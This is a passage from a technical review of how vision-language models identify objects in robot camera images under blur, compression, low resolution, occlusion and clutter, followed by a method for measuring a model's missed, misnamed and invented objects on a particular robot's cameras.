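Tests of other faults usually start with clear images and damage them with software. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change, most at three strengths, and tested 11 open models. On MMBench, a broad test of visual perception, the strongest JPEG compression lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL models by 0.3 percentage points and those of InternVL3.5 models by 0.6. The strongest motion blur lowered InternVL3.5 scores by 7.3 points. Zoom blur, the outward smear a camera makes when it moves forward, lowered the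 two families' scores by 11 and 13 points.

How bad a picture looks to a person did not reliably predict how far the models' scores fell. Strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest that encoders are less affected by changes in brightness or colour than by changes to the arrangement of pixels inside a patch.

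Open-vocabulary detectors find objects named in free text and draw boxes around them, so a developer might use one to check a VLM's list of objects. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (Wu, 2025) tested six of them on 5,000 COCO photographs, each damaged in four ways at five levels of severity. It scored them by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, names them correctly and places their boxes accurately.

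| Detector | Original | JPEG quality 20 | JPEG quality 0 | Darkened (gamma 0.4) | Strongest noise | Mildest blur | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT B/32 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| OWL-ViT B/16 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 9.4 |
| OWLv2 B/16 | 31.2 | 32.4 | 4.2 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 33.9 | 22.5 |
| OWLv2 L/14 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 8.6 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 26.0 |
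| Grounding DINO Tiny | 31.3 | 23.5 | 1.6 | 28.5 | 18.1 | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| Detic | 22.8 | 16.7 | 0.2 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 8.7 |

The strongest blur, which averaged each pixel over a 12 × 12 square, roughly halved the scores of Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT B/32 and cut those of OWL-ViT B/16 and Detic by about 62%. OWLv2's scores fell less. Only the most extreme compression made every detector nearly useless.

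The "original" scores for OWLv2 are doubtful. OWLv2 B/16 scored 31.2 on undamaged photographs but 36.9 on slightly brightened ones, and such a small change is unlikely to help that much. Even without the original scores, the effect of blur is clear, as OWLv2 B/16 fell from 33.9 under the mildest blur to 22.5 under the strongest. Part of this loss may come from less accurate boxes, which matter less when the goal is only to list the objects.

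Results from robot tasks also show larger losses from blur than from compression or random noise. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.0% of its tasks with clear images, 51.1% with heavily compressed ones and 38.5% with strongly blurred ones. In *StableVLA* (2026), a robot control program succeeded on one set of simulated tasks 96% of the time with clear images, 83% with the strongest random noise and 20% with the strongest motion blur. Both papers measured task success, so they are indirect evidence about naming objects.

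### When worse images seem to help

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) added noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow or fog to images from several tests. The models' scores sometimes stayed the same or even rose. The table shows scores on clear images, followed by scores with motion blur.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
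|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | 23.3 → 24.4 | 26.5 → 25.2 | 61.6 → 56.6 |
| ScienceQA (questions with images) | 64.9 → 65.1 | 71.3 → 71.5 | 79.3 → 75.8 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 58.2 → 54.3 | 63.8 → 55.1 | 77.9 → 61.4 |
| MME perception (points) | 1,510 → 1,455 | 1,494 → 1,455 | 1,515 → 1,397 |

Motion blur raised accuracy only for the LLaVA models on reasoning tests, and by about one point or less. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the newest of the three, lost accuracy on every test in the table. All three models lost points on reading text and on MME's perception questions, which include object recognition.

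Xing and colleagues propose that damage to an image can hide irrelevant detail, helping a model focus on the parts that matter. They measured how widely LLaVA-1.5's attention spread over the image while it answered ScienceQA questions. The attention generally became more concentrated as the damage increased. But attention can be concentrated on the wrong place, and the analysis doesn't show that this concentration explains which answers changed from wrong to right.

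A simpler explanation is that some questions hardly depend on the image. Saxena and colleagues checked this by removing the images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 7 points higher with images than without, and it beat its clear-image score in 74% of the settings with damaged images. On MMBench, images raised its score by 48 points, and it beat its clear-image score in only 24% of those settings. The relationship is loose, since Gemma 3 gained only 11 points from images on MMMU-Pro but improved in just 3% of settings. Most of the apparent improvements were also small enough to be due to chance.

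Some of the scores Xing and colleagues report also look faulty. Two Phi models score exactly the same on foggy and clear images in every category, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions after software restores the images. The main losses on text and recognition fit the other studies, but a gain of a point or less is weak evidence.

The paradox is therefore no reason to accept blurred robot frames. Blur may help a model ignore background texture around a large diagram, but a 10-pixel smear removes most of what identifies a bottle 12 pixels wide. A model may still give the right answer by guessing from the rest of the kitchen, and a test with only typical kitchen objects would count that guess as successful recognition.

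### How real robot images differ

All the tests of blur, noise and compression above used synthetic faults. *Res-Bench* also shrank its images artificially, but robot software shrinks frames in much the same way. The blurred smart-glasses photographs in WearVQA were real, but they showed different scenes from the clear ones.

Synthetic blur is usually uniform across the picture. *RobustVLA* (2025) applies what it calls "motion blur", although the blur spreads equally in all directions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is more realistic because it smears the image in a random direction. When a real camera moves sideways, near objects smear more than distant ones. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the gripper can stay sharp while everything on the counter blurs. Software that measures the sharpness of the whole frame could therefore accept a bad picture because the gripper's edges are sharp.

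Real faults also tend to occur together. In a dim cupboard, the camera may lengthen its exposure, which adds blur, and amplify the signal, which makes noise more visible. Its noise reduction may then remove fine texture. Robots often send compressed video, whose quality can drop during fast movement, while these tests compressed still images with JPEG. A small loss of accuracy in these tests is therefore only weak evidence that video compression does little harm.

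### Reducing blur at the camera

The simplest remedy is to stop the arm before taking the picture, which disrupts little when the robot is choosing its next task. In the earlier example, the arm would have to slow from 50 cm/s to about 3 cm/s to keep the blur under one pixel. This arithmetic and the accuracy losses on synthetic blur both support pausing, but there seems to be no published test in which a VLM reads the same scene from a moving and a stationary robot.

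If the robot can't pause, a shorter exposure helps. Cutting it from 20 to 2 milliseconds reduces the blur from 16 pixels to under 2, but the camera collects only a tenth of the light. Amplifying the signal restores the brightness but leaves a noisier picture.

Evidence is mixed on whether it is worthwhile to shorten the exposure, which reduces motion blur but adds noise. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read text better with noise than with motion blur (65.5% against 61.4%), and the control program in *StableVLA* also tolerated noise better. However, InternVL3.5 lost more to strong noise (12.4 points) than to strong motion blur (7.3 points). Each study set its own levels of noise and blur, so the results can't be used to predict the effect of a particular exposure setting. Adding a lamp avoids the trade-off by providing enough light for a short exposure.

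Software that removes blur afterwards is less dependable. Xing and colleagues found that one such program, NAFNet, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on motion-blurred text from 61.4% to 70.3%, still below the 77.9% for clear images. NAFNet didn't help with defocus blur. A processed picture may also contain letters or edges that weren't in the scene, even if it looks sharper to a person. SUPIR, which generates plausible new detail, lowered the motion-blur score to 38.3%.

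### Getting more pixels onto small objects

The easiest way to give the model more detail is to avoid shrinking the frame. If the camera records 1,920 pixels across and the robot's software reduces the frame to 640, the bottle at 2 m goes from 35 pixels to 12. *Res-Bench* supports sending the larger frame, particularly when the model has to read labels. *CIVET* (2025) found that enlarging images of synthetic objects from 336 to 672 pixels raised accuracy, but going to 1,344 did not improve it significantly further.

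Higher resolution can occasionally reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on large architectural drawings, its F1 score fell from 0.89 with 1,600-pixel images to 0.33 in high-resolution mode. Those drawings were far larger than most robot frames, but developers should still compare both settings on a few images before adopting a new mode.

Cropping keeps detail that would be lost if the service shrank the whole frame. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), GPT-4o was 7 points less accurate on small text in photographs than on medium-sized text. Cropping by hand significantly improved every model's accuracy on both sizes, but the person cropping already knew where the answer was.

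A robot can instead divide the frame into a fixed grid of crops. Shi and colleagues give two rules for doing this safely. An object should never appear smaller in a crop than in the whole image, and neighbouring crops should overlap by at least the size of one object. Without overlap, a 2 × 2 grid cut through 9% to 19% of their targets. On drawings, following these rules raised Gemini 4's recall from 85% to 98% but used 7.5 times as many input tokens. GPT-6.1 had little to gain because its recall was already 97% without cropping.

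On photographs, a 2 × 2 grid at the original scale raised F1 on small objects by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is the closest evidence for a cluttered counter, though the models had to find copies of a known object rather than list everything in view.

Enlarging a frame that already has all its original pixels adds visual tokens but no new detail. The extra tokens can still help. When Shi and colleagues increased Gemini 3.8's token budget without changing the pixels, its recall of 8-pixel targets rose from 44% to 71%. But in tests by Saxena and colleagues, "upsample" was the most harmful change on MMBench, lowering every model's score by at least 26 points at full strength. They blame resizing artefacts. Because these results conflict, a developer should test enlargement on real frames before relying on it.

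In *Res-Bench*, enlarging images from 224 to 448 pixels with a method that fills in plausible detail raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%. Accuracy was 53.2% on images that were 448 pixels without enlargement.

Some models can now zoom in by themselves. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's robotics model read instruments such as pressure gauges correctly 86% of the time, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code to measure the needle's position. Boston Dynamics' Spot robot photographs such instruments on inspection rounds, so the task is close to real robot work. The seven-point gain comes from zooming and measurement together, and the model knew in advance that it had to read a gauge.

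Reading a scene is harder because nothing prompts a model to zoom in on an object it hasn't detected. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 sometimes laid a regular grid of crops over a drawing to get around this. It reached an F1 of 0.97 on full sheets, against 0.91 when the researchers supplied the crops. Zooming agents built on Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL scored only 0.64 and 0.21 over all drawings. They counted as accurately as with supplied crops but often gave the wrong positions, apparently because they failed to convert locations in a crop back to the full picture. These position errors matter less for listing objects than for telling a robot arm where to reach.

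When the original frame lacks the detail, the robot has to take another picture. Driving from 2 m to 50 cm away widens the bottle from 12 pixels to 47 and captures detail that enlarging the first frame can't add. The robot should still stop before taking the picture, because moving closer enlarges the blur from sideways motion as much as it enlarges the bottle. The robot also needs to know where to drive, so the first reading should list the bottle as "small white object, unidentified" rather than omit it or guess a name.

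## Occlusion and clutter in homes and laboratories

The kitchen counter would be hard to interpret even in a sharp, well-aimed picture. The edge of the frame cuts off part of the pill bottle, the black peeler blends into the dark pan, and the chopping board and onion make a knife seem likely. These three problems tend to produce different errors, even though all of them can be called clutter.

Occlusion hides details that a vision-language model uses to identify objects. If a cereal box covers a bottle's label, the model may identify the bottle by what its cap looks like. If only a sliver of the bottle is visible, the model will probably leave it out.

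Crowding leaves objects' features visible but makes it hard to tell which features belong to which object. A model can mistake two stacked bowls for one, count a rack of tubes as several objects, or give a tool the name of a similar one beside it.

A familiar setting mainly leads to invented objects, as POPE's co-occurrence questions show, especially where something blocks the view.

### Finding a partly hidden object

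Kim, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *CLARO*, tested how well robot systems find a named object in a pile. They simulated a robot arm at a table with a fixed overhead camera and ran 600 trials with scenes drawn from 395 household objects. For each target, they divided the number of its pixels visible in the pile by the number that would be visible with nothing in the way. The table shows how often each system located its target, in percent.

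| System | Model | At least 40% of target visible | Less than 40% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARO | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| OWG | GPT-5.4 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| ThinkGrasp | GPT-5.4 | 73.8 | 68.8 |
| RoboDexVLM | GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| GraspMAS | GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 55.0 |
| UnoGrasp | Specially trained VLM | 52.7 | 46.1 |

All six systems did worse when less of the target was visible, but none lost more than eight percentage points. With 250 trials in one group and 350 in the other, chance could explain any single drop. The systems were also tested on the same scenes, so the six drops together are weaker evidence than drops in six separate experiments would be.

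Most of the systems could move objects and look again, so these small losses don't mean that a VLM can read a single picture of a pile almost as well as one of a tidy table. GraspMAS, which averaged only about one action per trial, came closest to relying on a single look, and it had the largest drop. The instruction also named the target, so the model knew what to look for, and the researchers had removed objects that people would struggle to recognise from above.

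The scores are also hard to read as recognition rates. OWG retrieved its target in 83.3% of the easier trials, although it reportedly located the target in only 76.1%. It may have picked up some targets by luck while clearing other objects, or the test for locating an object may have been stricter than a successful grasp requires.

Other tests of occlusion are less informative about naming objects. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) hid objects in simulated scenes and measured how often robot control programs completed their tasks. Most programs did much worse as more of the target object was hidden, and several failed almost completely when the object's destination was hidden. For *Beyond the Visible* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues built 1,365 test images by layering objects over one another, and wrote questions about the occlusion. This method controls what is hidden, but composite images are only an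 indirect substitute for images of a real drawer.

### Neighbours that attract the wrong name

Objects that don't hide the target can still cause errors. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, added between one and twelve irrelevant objects to simulated tabletop tasks, leaving at least half of the target visible. Success rates fell for the robot control programs CogACT (from 74.3% to 48.0%), π0 (from 71.1% to 47.0%) and SpatialVLA (from 58.7% to 24.0%).

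Some robots picked up the wrong object. One took a screwdriver instead of a similarly shaped spoon. Another took a blue, box-shaped can of Spam instead of a green, cylindrical can of 7UP, so resemblance doesn't explain every mistake. Many other failures were collisions or poor grasps, so success dropped much more than recognition did.

Rasouli and colleagues also conclude that success was lower when an added object partly hid the target, but their figures don't establish this. CogACT's 34.8% without occlusion and 13.2% with it add up to its overall success rate of 48.0%, and the figures for π0 and SpatialVLA also add up to their overall rates. The figures therefore seem to be shares of all trials, which don't show whether occlusion made the task harder unless we know how many trials included it.

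Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, found that models hallucinated more when they had to attend to several objects at once than to just one. The mix of object types in the question also affected the errors, which suggests that the models were partly following patterns instead of checking each object. The models tested are now old, but a request to list everything on a counter still requires attention to many objects at once.

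Newer models still misidentify what is in an image when the important detail is small. Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTVISTA*, wrote 209 difficult tasks based on detailed photographs, screenshots and diagrams. The models could search the web and edit images, but the best, Gemini 3 Pro, solved only 27.3% of the tasks. Visual misidentification was the most common cause of failure in all four models whose errors the researchers analysed.

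A model could identify everything correctly and still fail at a later search or calculation, so that low score is not a recognition rate. Gemini 3 Flash assigned the causes of failure, so their order is approximate. The failures are still relevant to robots, because models often zoomed in on the right area but misread it when the image was blurry or the distinguishing detail was subtle.

### Listing everything in a crowded picture

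A robot that doesn't yet know what is on the counter needs a complete list. Lilja, Hübel and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models can produce one in *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping*, although they used web photographs and driving scenes. They gave models an image and asked them to name every visible object and mark its position with a point. They then measured the percentage of labelled objects that had a point on them, and the percentage that had both a point and the right name.

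The researchers trained SceneLM, a version of Qwen3-VL, to keep lists of objects. The "dense" version learned from images with many more labels. LVIS labels COCO photographs with over a thousand kinds of object, including many small and uncommon ones.

| Model | COCO: located | COCO: located and named | LVIS: located | LVIS: located and named | Objects listed per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
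| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51 | 39 | 30 | 15 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51 | 38 | 30 | 16 | 31.2 |
| SceneLM-4B | 65 | 41 | 42 | 21 | 8.7 |
| SceneLM-4B, dense | 69 | 43 | 53 | 28 | 26.9 |

When asked to list objects and point to them, Qwen3-VL-8B located about half of those labelled in COCO and less than a third of those labelled in LVIS. When POPE asked whether a labelled object was present, the same model correctly said yes about 85% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the listing test also counts an object as missed if the model's point falls slightly outside it. The test rejects correct synonyms too, so the scores that require a correct name are too low. Even so, a model that recognises a peeler when asked about it may well leave it off its list.

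Qwen3-VL-8B wrote more than three times as many entries per image as the standard SceneLM but located fewer objects, partly because it got stuck repeating objects in 20% of the images. Qwen3-VL-4B did so in 40%. SceneLM's training stopped this repetition, which suggests that the Qwen models missed some objects because of how they wrote their lists rather than because they couldn't see them.

Asking the model to correct its list may make the list less accurate. Lilja and colleagues gave models an image and a list to which they had added wrong names, wrong positions, duplicates and invented objects. Qwen3-VL-8B changed 86% of the entries that were already correct and deleted almost none of those it should have. SceneLM-4B changed 15% of the correct entries and deleted 72% of those it should have.

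SceneLM was trained on this exact task, and the models that weren't might do better with simpler questions. None of those models was a leading commercial one. Still, a second request to "check the list" may not remove a knife that a model has listed by mistake.

### A robot in a laboratory and an office

Lilja and colleagues also ran SceneLM on a Spot robot. They used the smaller 2B version, compressed to run on the robot's own computer. It processed a new image each time the robot moved half a metre, then added, changed or removed entries in a written list of objects and their positions.

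In a laboratory with many deliberately arranged objects, the final list contained 35 of the 44 objects in the researchers' inventory, or 80%. Most of the missing objects were small or thin, so they covered few pixels. With only 44 objects, the true rate for similar scenes could be from about 65% to 89%. The paper's appendix gives 35 of 44 for the laboratory alone, but its main text gives the same figure for the laboratory, an office and an outdoor campus together.

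The office was more cluttered and had many pieces of similar furniture. SceneLM's main problems there were vaguer names and duplicate entries, rather than missed objects. It called a leather armchair a "dark chair" and listed one server rack as several computer towers. Lilja and colleagues don't give a recall figure or an error rate for the office.

They report that completely invented objects were rare in all three places. This is encouraging, because offices and laboratories are full of things that commonly appear together. But they give no rate, and an inventory of chosen objects can show only what the robot missed. To measure how often the robot invented objects, every entry in its list would have to be checked.

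Several features of SceneLM could explain why it listed so few nonexistent objects. Its training included deleting false entries, it had views of many objects from more than one position, and it had to give a location for everything it listed. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately in the deployment, so the result is little evidence of how often a general-purpose VLM would list nonexistent objects when describing one picture.

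Duplicates also matter to a proposer, even if they are rare. Listing an armchair twice may do no harm, but listing a mug twice can produce a task to fetch a second mug. The duplicate entry is false even though the model didn't invent a new kind of object.

### The wheelbarrow that wasn't there

In Google DeepMind's April 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Graesser and Xu compare how three models point to requested items in a cluttered scene of tools. Two of the requested items, a wheelbarrow and a Ryobi drill, were absent. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 correctly found two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers, and didn't point to either absent item.

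In the same picture, the earlier Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors and wrongly reported a wheelbarrow. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, did nearly as well as the new robotics model but was less accurate on the pliers.

The comparison used the same picture and request for both models, but it is a single example that the company chose, so it can't show how often either model reports objects that aren't there. The request also named the wheelbarrow, which made it more like a POPE question than a free description. A wheelbarrow would fit with the garden tools in the scene, so the older model may have inferred it from the setting.

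LLM Reference's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview*, a third-party catalogue entry, gives a broader score for pointing and counting, with 61% accuracy for ER 1.5 and 80% for ER 1.6. This supports the claim of a general improvement, but the score doesn't show whether wrong counts came from missed, merged or invented objects. Google retired ER 1.6 on August 31, 2026, after releasing ER 2, so a developer starting now can't rely on either older model's behaviour.

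### When the robot sees the object but drops it

Robot success rates combine recognition with movement, and clutter makes both harder, so the two need to be measured separately, as home trials from before the current models show. In 2023, the HomeRobot project's baseline system found an object and moved it to another place in about 20% of its real-world attempts. OK-Robot, a 2024 system, succeeded in 58.5% of its attempts in ten homes, and in about 82% when the surroundings were less cluttered.

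OK-Robot's most common failure was retrieving the wrong object or place from its memory of the home (9.3%), followed by unsuitable grasps (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%). The system matched a text query to stored images rather than writing a description of each scene, so the 9.3% doesn't measure a modern VLM's error rate.

In the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, grasping was a larger problem than locating the target. From the easier to the harder simulated scenes, CLARO's rate of locating the target fell by 1.9 percentage points, while its grasp success rate fell by 15.1 points, from 60.4% to 45.3%.

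The researchers then ran CLARO on a real arm with a camera pointed at the table from the front. It retrieved the target in 97.5% of 40 trials with up to seven well-spaced objects, and in 80.0% of 40 trials with eight or more densely packed ones. In some of the crowded scenes, the target was completely hidden at first. Failed grasps and pushes made up 80.4% of the failure events, and errors in outlining objects made up the other 19.6%.

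These are good results for real clutter, and they show that not all of the 20% failure rate in crowded scenes comes from failing to recognise objects. However, CLARO always had a specific object to look for, and a model that has to find unknown objects in a scene doesn't have that help.

### Glassware, identical bottles and small labels

Most of a clear beaker's pixels show the bench behind it, so a model has to rely on the rim, reflections and any markings on the glass. Two beakers, one behind the other, are harder still because the edges of one show through the other. This should cause models to miss objects or merge them, but none of the tests above scores glassware separately.

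Clear glass can also cause position errors, because depth cameras often measure the surface behind it. A system such as SceneLM uses depth to turn a point in the picture into a position in the room, so it could name a beaker correctly but place it too far away. If the robot then saw the beaker from another side, the system might add it as a new object. Lilja and colleagues found more duplicates on the real robot than in their benchmarks and suspected that errors in the robot's estimate of its own position were the cause, but they didn't test glassware separately.

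Instrument reading is the closest task here with measured results. It includes sight glasses, the transparent windows that show how much liquid is in a tank or pipe. To read one, a model has to find the liquid's surface and allow for the camera's angle. ER 1.6 scored 86% on Google's April test, but that score also covers gauges and other instruments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of glass.

The score also depended heavily on which instruments Google chose. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces Google's July results on a more general instrument-reading test. ER 1.6 scored only 52.8%, compared with 53.0% for Claude Opus 5, 61.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7% for ER 2. Results in a laboratory with unusual instruments will therefore probably be closer to the July figures than to the April one.

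Near-identical containers pose a different problem, because a model may see two bottles of clear liquid clearly and still describe both as "clear bottle". Both descriptions are accurate, but a proposer can't use them to identify the bottle that holds ethanol. SceneLM's office results show a mild form of this, with vague names for similar furniture. Lilja and colleagues also note that a text-only record becomes ambiguous when several objects have similar descriptions.

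Such bottles may differ by only a few letters on the label, which may be too small to read or turned away from the camera. Barcodes are safer, since ordinary software can read them and report when it fails. In its model card for the newer *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which would exclude choosing medicines by their labels.

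### Moving things and looking again

The most direct way to deal with an object that hides another is to move it. CLARO could push objects aside as well as pick them up. Without pushing, its success in retrieving targets fell from 88.6% to 60.0% in the more crowded simulated scenes, and from 89.5% to 77.4% in the others. Pushing revealed hidden objects but also made grasping easier, so the improvement isn't due to perception alone.

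The robot also has to take a new picture after each movement. When Kim and colleagues stopped CLARO from revising its plan after seeing the result of an action, success in crowded scenes fell to 56.6%. The full method also helped when other models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The robot retrieved 85.2% of the targets in crowded scenes with the open Qwen3.5-397B and 78.2% with GPT-5.4.

In CLARO's memory, text about earlier actions and results was more useful than past images. Removing the text lowered success in crowded scenes by 26.9 points, compared with 8.2 for removing the images. A proposer could keep a similar written record, noting for example that the robot moved the cereal box and then found a white bottle behind it.

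Comparing the lists from before and after a movement can also expose doubtful entries. If the robot moves only the cereal box, a new object behind it is plausible, but if an object across the counter is listed first as a mug and then as a bowl, at least one of the readings is wrong. This check relies on most of the scene staying the same, and Kim and colleagues didn't test it by itself.

Later views can correct errors from earlier ones. When the robot got closer, SceneLM changed "book" to "notepad". It also removed a nonexistent rubbish bin from its list of objects, but it wrongly deleted a real thermos and water bottle too. A safer system would keep an object on the list, marked "not currently visible", until the robot has a clear view of the place where it last saw the object.

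More images may help general-purpose models too. In Su and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 36.8% of tasks that came with several images and 23.7% of those with one. The two sets of tasks differed, so the extra images may not explain the gap. In E3VQA, described earlier, an extra view could lower accuracy when only one of the two views contained the answer.

Asking about one region at a time is another way to reduce confusion between neighbouring objects. Lilja and colleagues labelled their training images this way, using software to outline each object and a model to describe only that part of the picture. People checked the labels on 100 images and found 85% fully correct with about eight objects per image, but only 69% with about 32. Crowded scenes are still harder to label with this method because the additional objects are often small fragments or hard to outline.

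Questions about a region should be open, such as "What is in this part of the picture?", so that they don't presuppose an object that may not be there. It also helps if models that work together use the same names for objects. CLARO used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to plan and to point at objects. When Molmo 2 did the pointing instead, the rate of locating targets in crowded scenes fell from 86.3% to 71.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the two models using different names for the same objects, though Molmo 2 may also have been worse at pointing.

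## Testing a model on a particular robot's cameras

A developer can measure a particular model's error rate on a particular robot's cameras by checking its answers on a few hundred frames. None of the results so far gives that rate. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Robot-WATCHDOG*. Their system monitors a robot arm for mistakes, and first uses Qwen3-VL-8B to find the relevant objects in the opening frame of each recording. They checked the model's answers for 341 recordings and sorted the failures by type. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

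| Result | Recordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All objects found and named correctly | 315 | 92.4% |
| At least one object missing | 18 | 5.3% |
| At least one wrong name | 6 | 1.8% |
| A badly wrong position | 2 | 0.6% |

When software repeated the request after any answer with too few objects, the share of correct recordings rose to 94.4%.

This is direct evidence from robot images, but the task was much easier than reading a scene because the prompt listed the objects to find, such as a glass, a plate, a fork and a knife. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the model reports objects that aren't there. The repeated requests also relied on knowing how many objects to expect. A proposer in an unfamiliar kitchen has neither the list nor the count, so a test for it has to leave both out of the prompt.

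### Fixing the model and its settings

A test result applies only to the set-up that produced it. The developer should record the exact model version (not a name such as "latest", which the provider can redirect to a new model), the prompt, the reasoning setting and every step that resizes, crops or compresses the image. Saving the image files exactly as the robot's software sends them to the model prevents most later doubts about what the model received.

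The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, should also match the one the robot will use. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to get stable results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score.

Asking about each frame several times and averaging the results is a better way to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions, or in a robot's case which frames, the test happens to include.

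### Choosing the frames

The frames should come from normal operation, picked at random from the moments when the proposer would request a scene reading. Some will show dirty dishes, a dim room or a gripper holding a towel. Blurred frames should stay in unless the robot's software will also reject them in use.

Some important conditions, such as working at night, may be rare. The developer can collect extra frames of these conditions and report the results separately. To include them in the overall error rate, the developer has to weight each condition by how often the robot encounters it.

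Developers usually adjust the prompt after seeing the model's first mistakes, so they need one set of frames for that and another for the final test. All frames from the same scene should go in the same set. Otherwise the test will contain near-copies of frames the developers have already used to improve the prompt.

### Listing what is really there

Next, a person lists the real objects, preferably while standing in the room, since the image alone may not show whether a white cylinder is a pill bottle. For each frame, the person marks which of these objects are visible. Ideally, two people do this separately, before either has read the model's answers.

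Labels from existing software or datasets work poorly for cluttered images. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) reports that even corrected COCO labels are less accurate for images with many objects. Label errors matter most when the model itself makes few errors. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE's labels, false positives in its random version almost doubled for most models.

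The developer also has to decide in advance which names count as correct. COCO's labellers were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a "bear" and whether an airport vehicle is a "car", and Neuhaus and Hein dropped such cases. A robot developer can often settle them by considering what the robot would do with the name:

| Real object | Correct | Too vague | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill bottle | medicine bottle, pill container | white bottle | salt shaker |
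| Frying pan | pan, skillet | cookware | saucepan lid |
| Vegetable peeler | peeler, potato peeler | kitchen tool | knife |

Vague names need their own category, because they are true but of little use to a proposer.

The list may still contain mistakes, and the model's answers can help find them. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), every model scored considerably higher after people corrected the labels, and in difficult cases the people often adopted GPT-4o's answer. Someone should therefore check the scene again when the model's answer differs from the list, and also check a sample of the matching answers. Checking only the differences can remove errors that lower the model's score but not errors that raise it.

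### Scoring the three errors

With the list and the accepted names ready, the tester scores each answer as follows:

1. Pair each entry in the model's answer with a visible object that it names correctly.
2. If a remaining entry refers to something at the position of a remaining object, count a misnamed object.
3. Count any other remaining entry as an invented object, or as a duplicate if it repeats an object already paired.
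4. Count any object still without an entry as missed.

On the kitchen counter, this gives one error of each kind. Missed and misnamed objects are best reported as shares of the visible objects, here one in seven each. Invented objects need a different denominator, such as the number of frames or the number of entries in the model's answers.

The second step requires each item's position. If the robot's normal prompt doesn't ask for positions, the tester can ask for them in a follow-up request, which leaves the original list unchanged.

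For every object, the tester should also note the camera, the object's width in pixels after resizing, the estimated length of any motion blur and roughly how much of the object is visible. Grouping the errors by these factors suggests what to fix. If most missed objects are only a few pixels wide, the robot should move closer. If most errors occur while the arm is moving, the robot should stop before taking an image.

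These factors often occur together, so simple averages can mislead. For example, wrist-camera frames may contain larger objects but more blur than head-camera frames. It is fairer to compare sharp and blurred frames in which the objects are of similar size. Such groups quickly become small, which makes the accuracy estimates imprecise. If the model names 20 of 25 objects correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 61% to 91%.

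### Isolating the effect of the camera

The procedure so far measures how often the model is wrong, but not how many of its errors are due to the robot's camera. To find that out, the tester leaves the scene unchanged and takes a well-framed photograph from where a person would stand, a frame from the head camera and a frame from the wrist camera. The tester then gives the model the same prompt with each image.

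Images from different cameras should show the same moment. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) used three synchronised cameras on a real robot and did not treat separate recordings from different camera positions as pairs. Each object also needs the same number in every image, so that two similar mugs don't get mixed up. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) links objects between head and gripper cameras by drawing coloured boxes around them. In a test of scene reading, only the tester's copy should have such boxes, since they would show the model where to look.

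Suppose the tester does this with 200 objects, all visible in both the photograph and the wrist-camera frame. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Correct from the wrist | Wrong or missed from the wrist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the photograph | 140 | 40 | 180 |
| Wrong or missed in the photograph | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, a loss of 15 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, checks whether chance could explain the loss. It uses only the 50 objects whose result changed. If the camera made no difference, about 25 of them would be correct only in the photograph and 25 only from the wrist. The actual split is 40 to 10, and the test statistic is:

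(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 900 / 50 = 18

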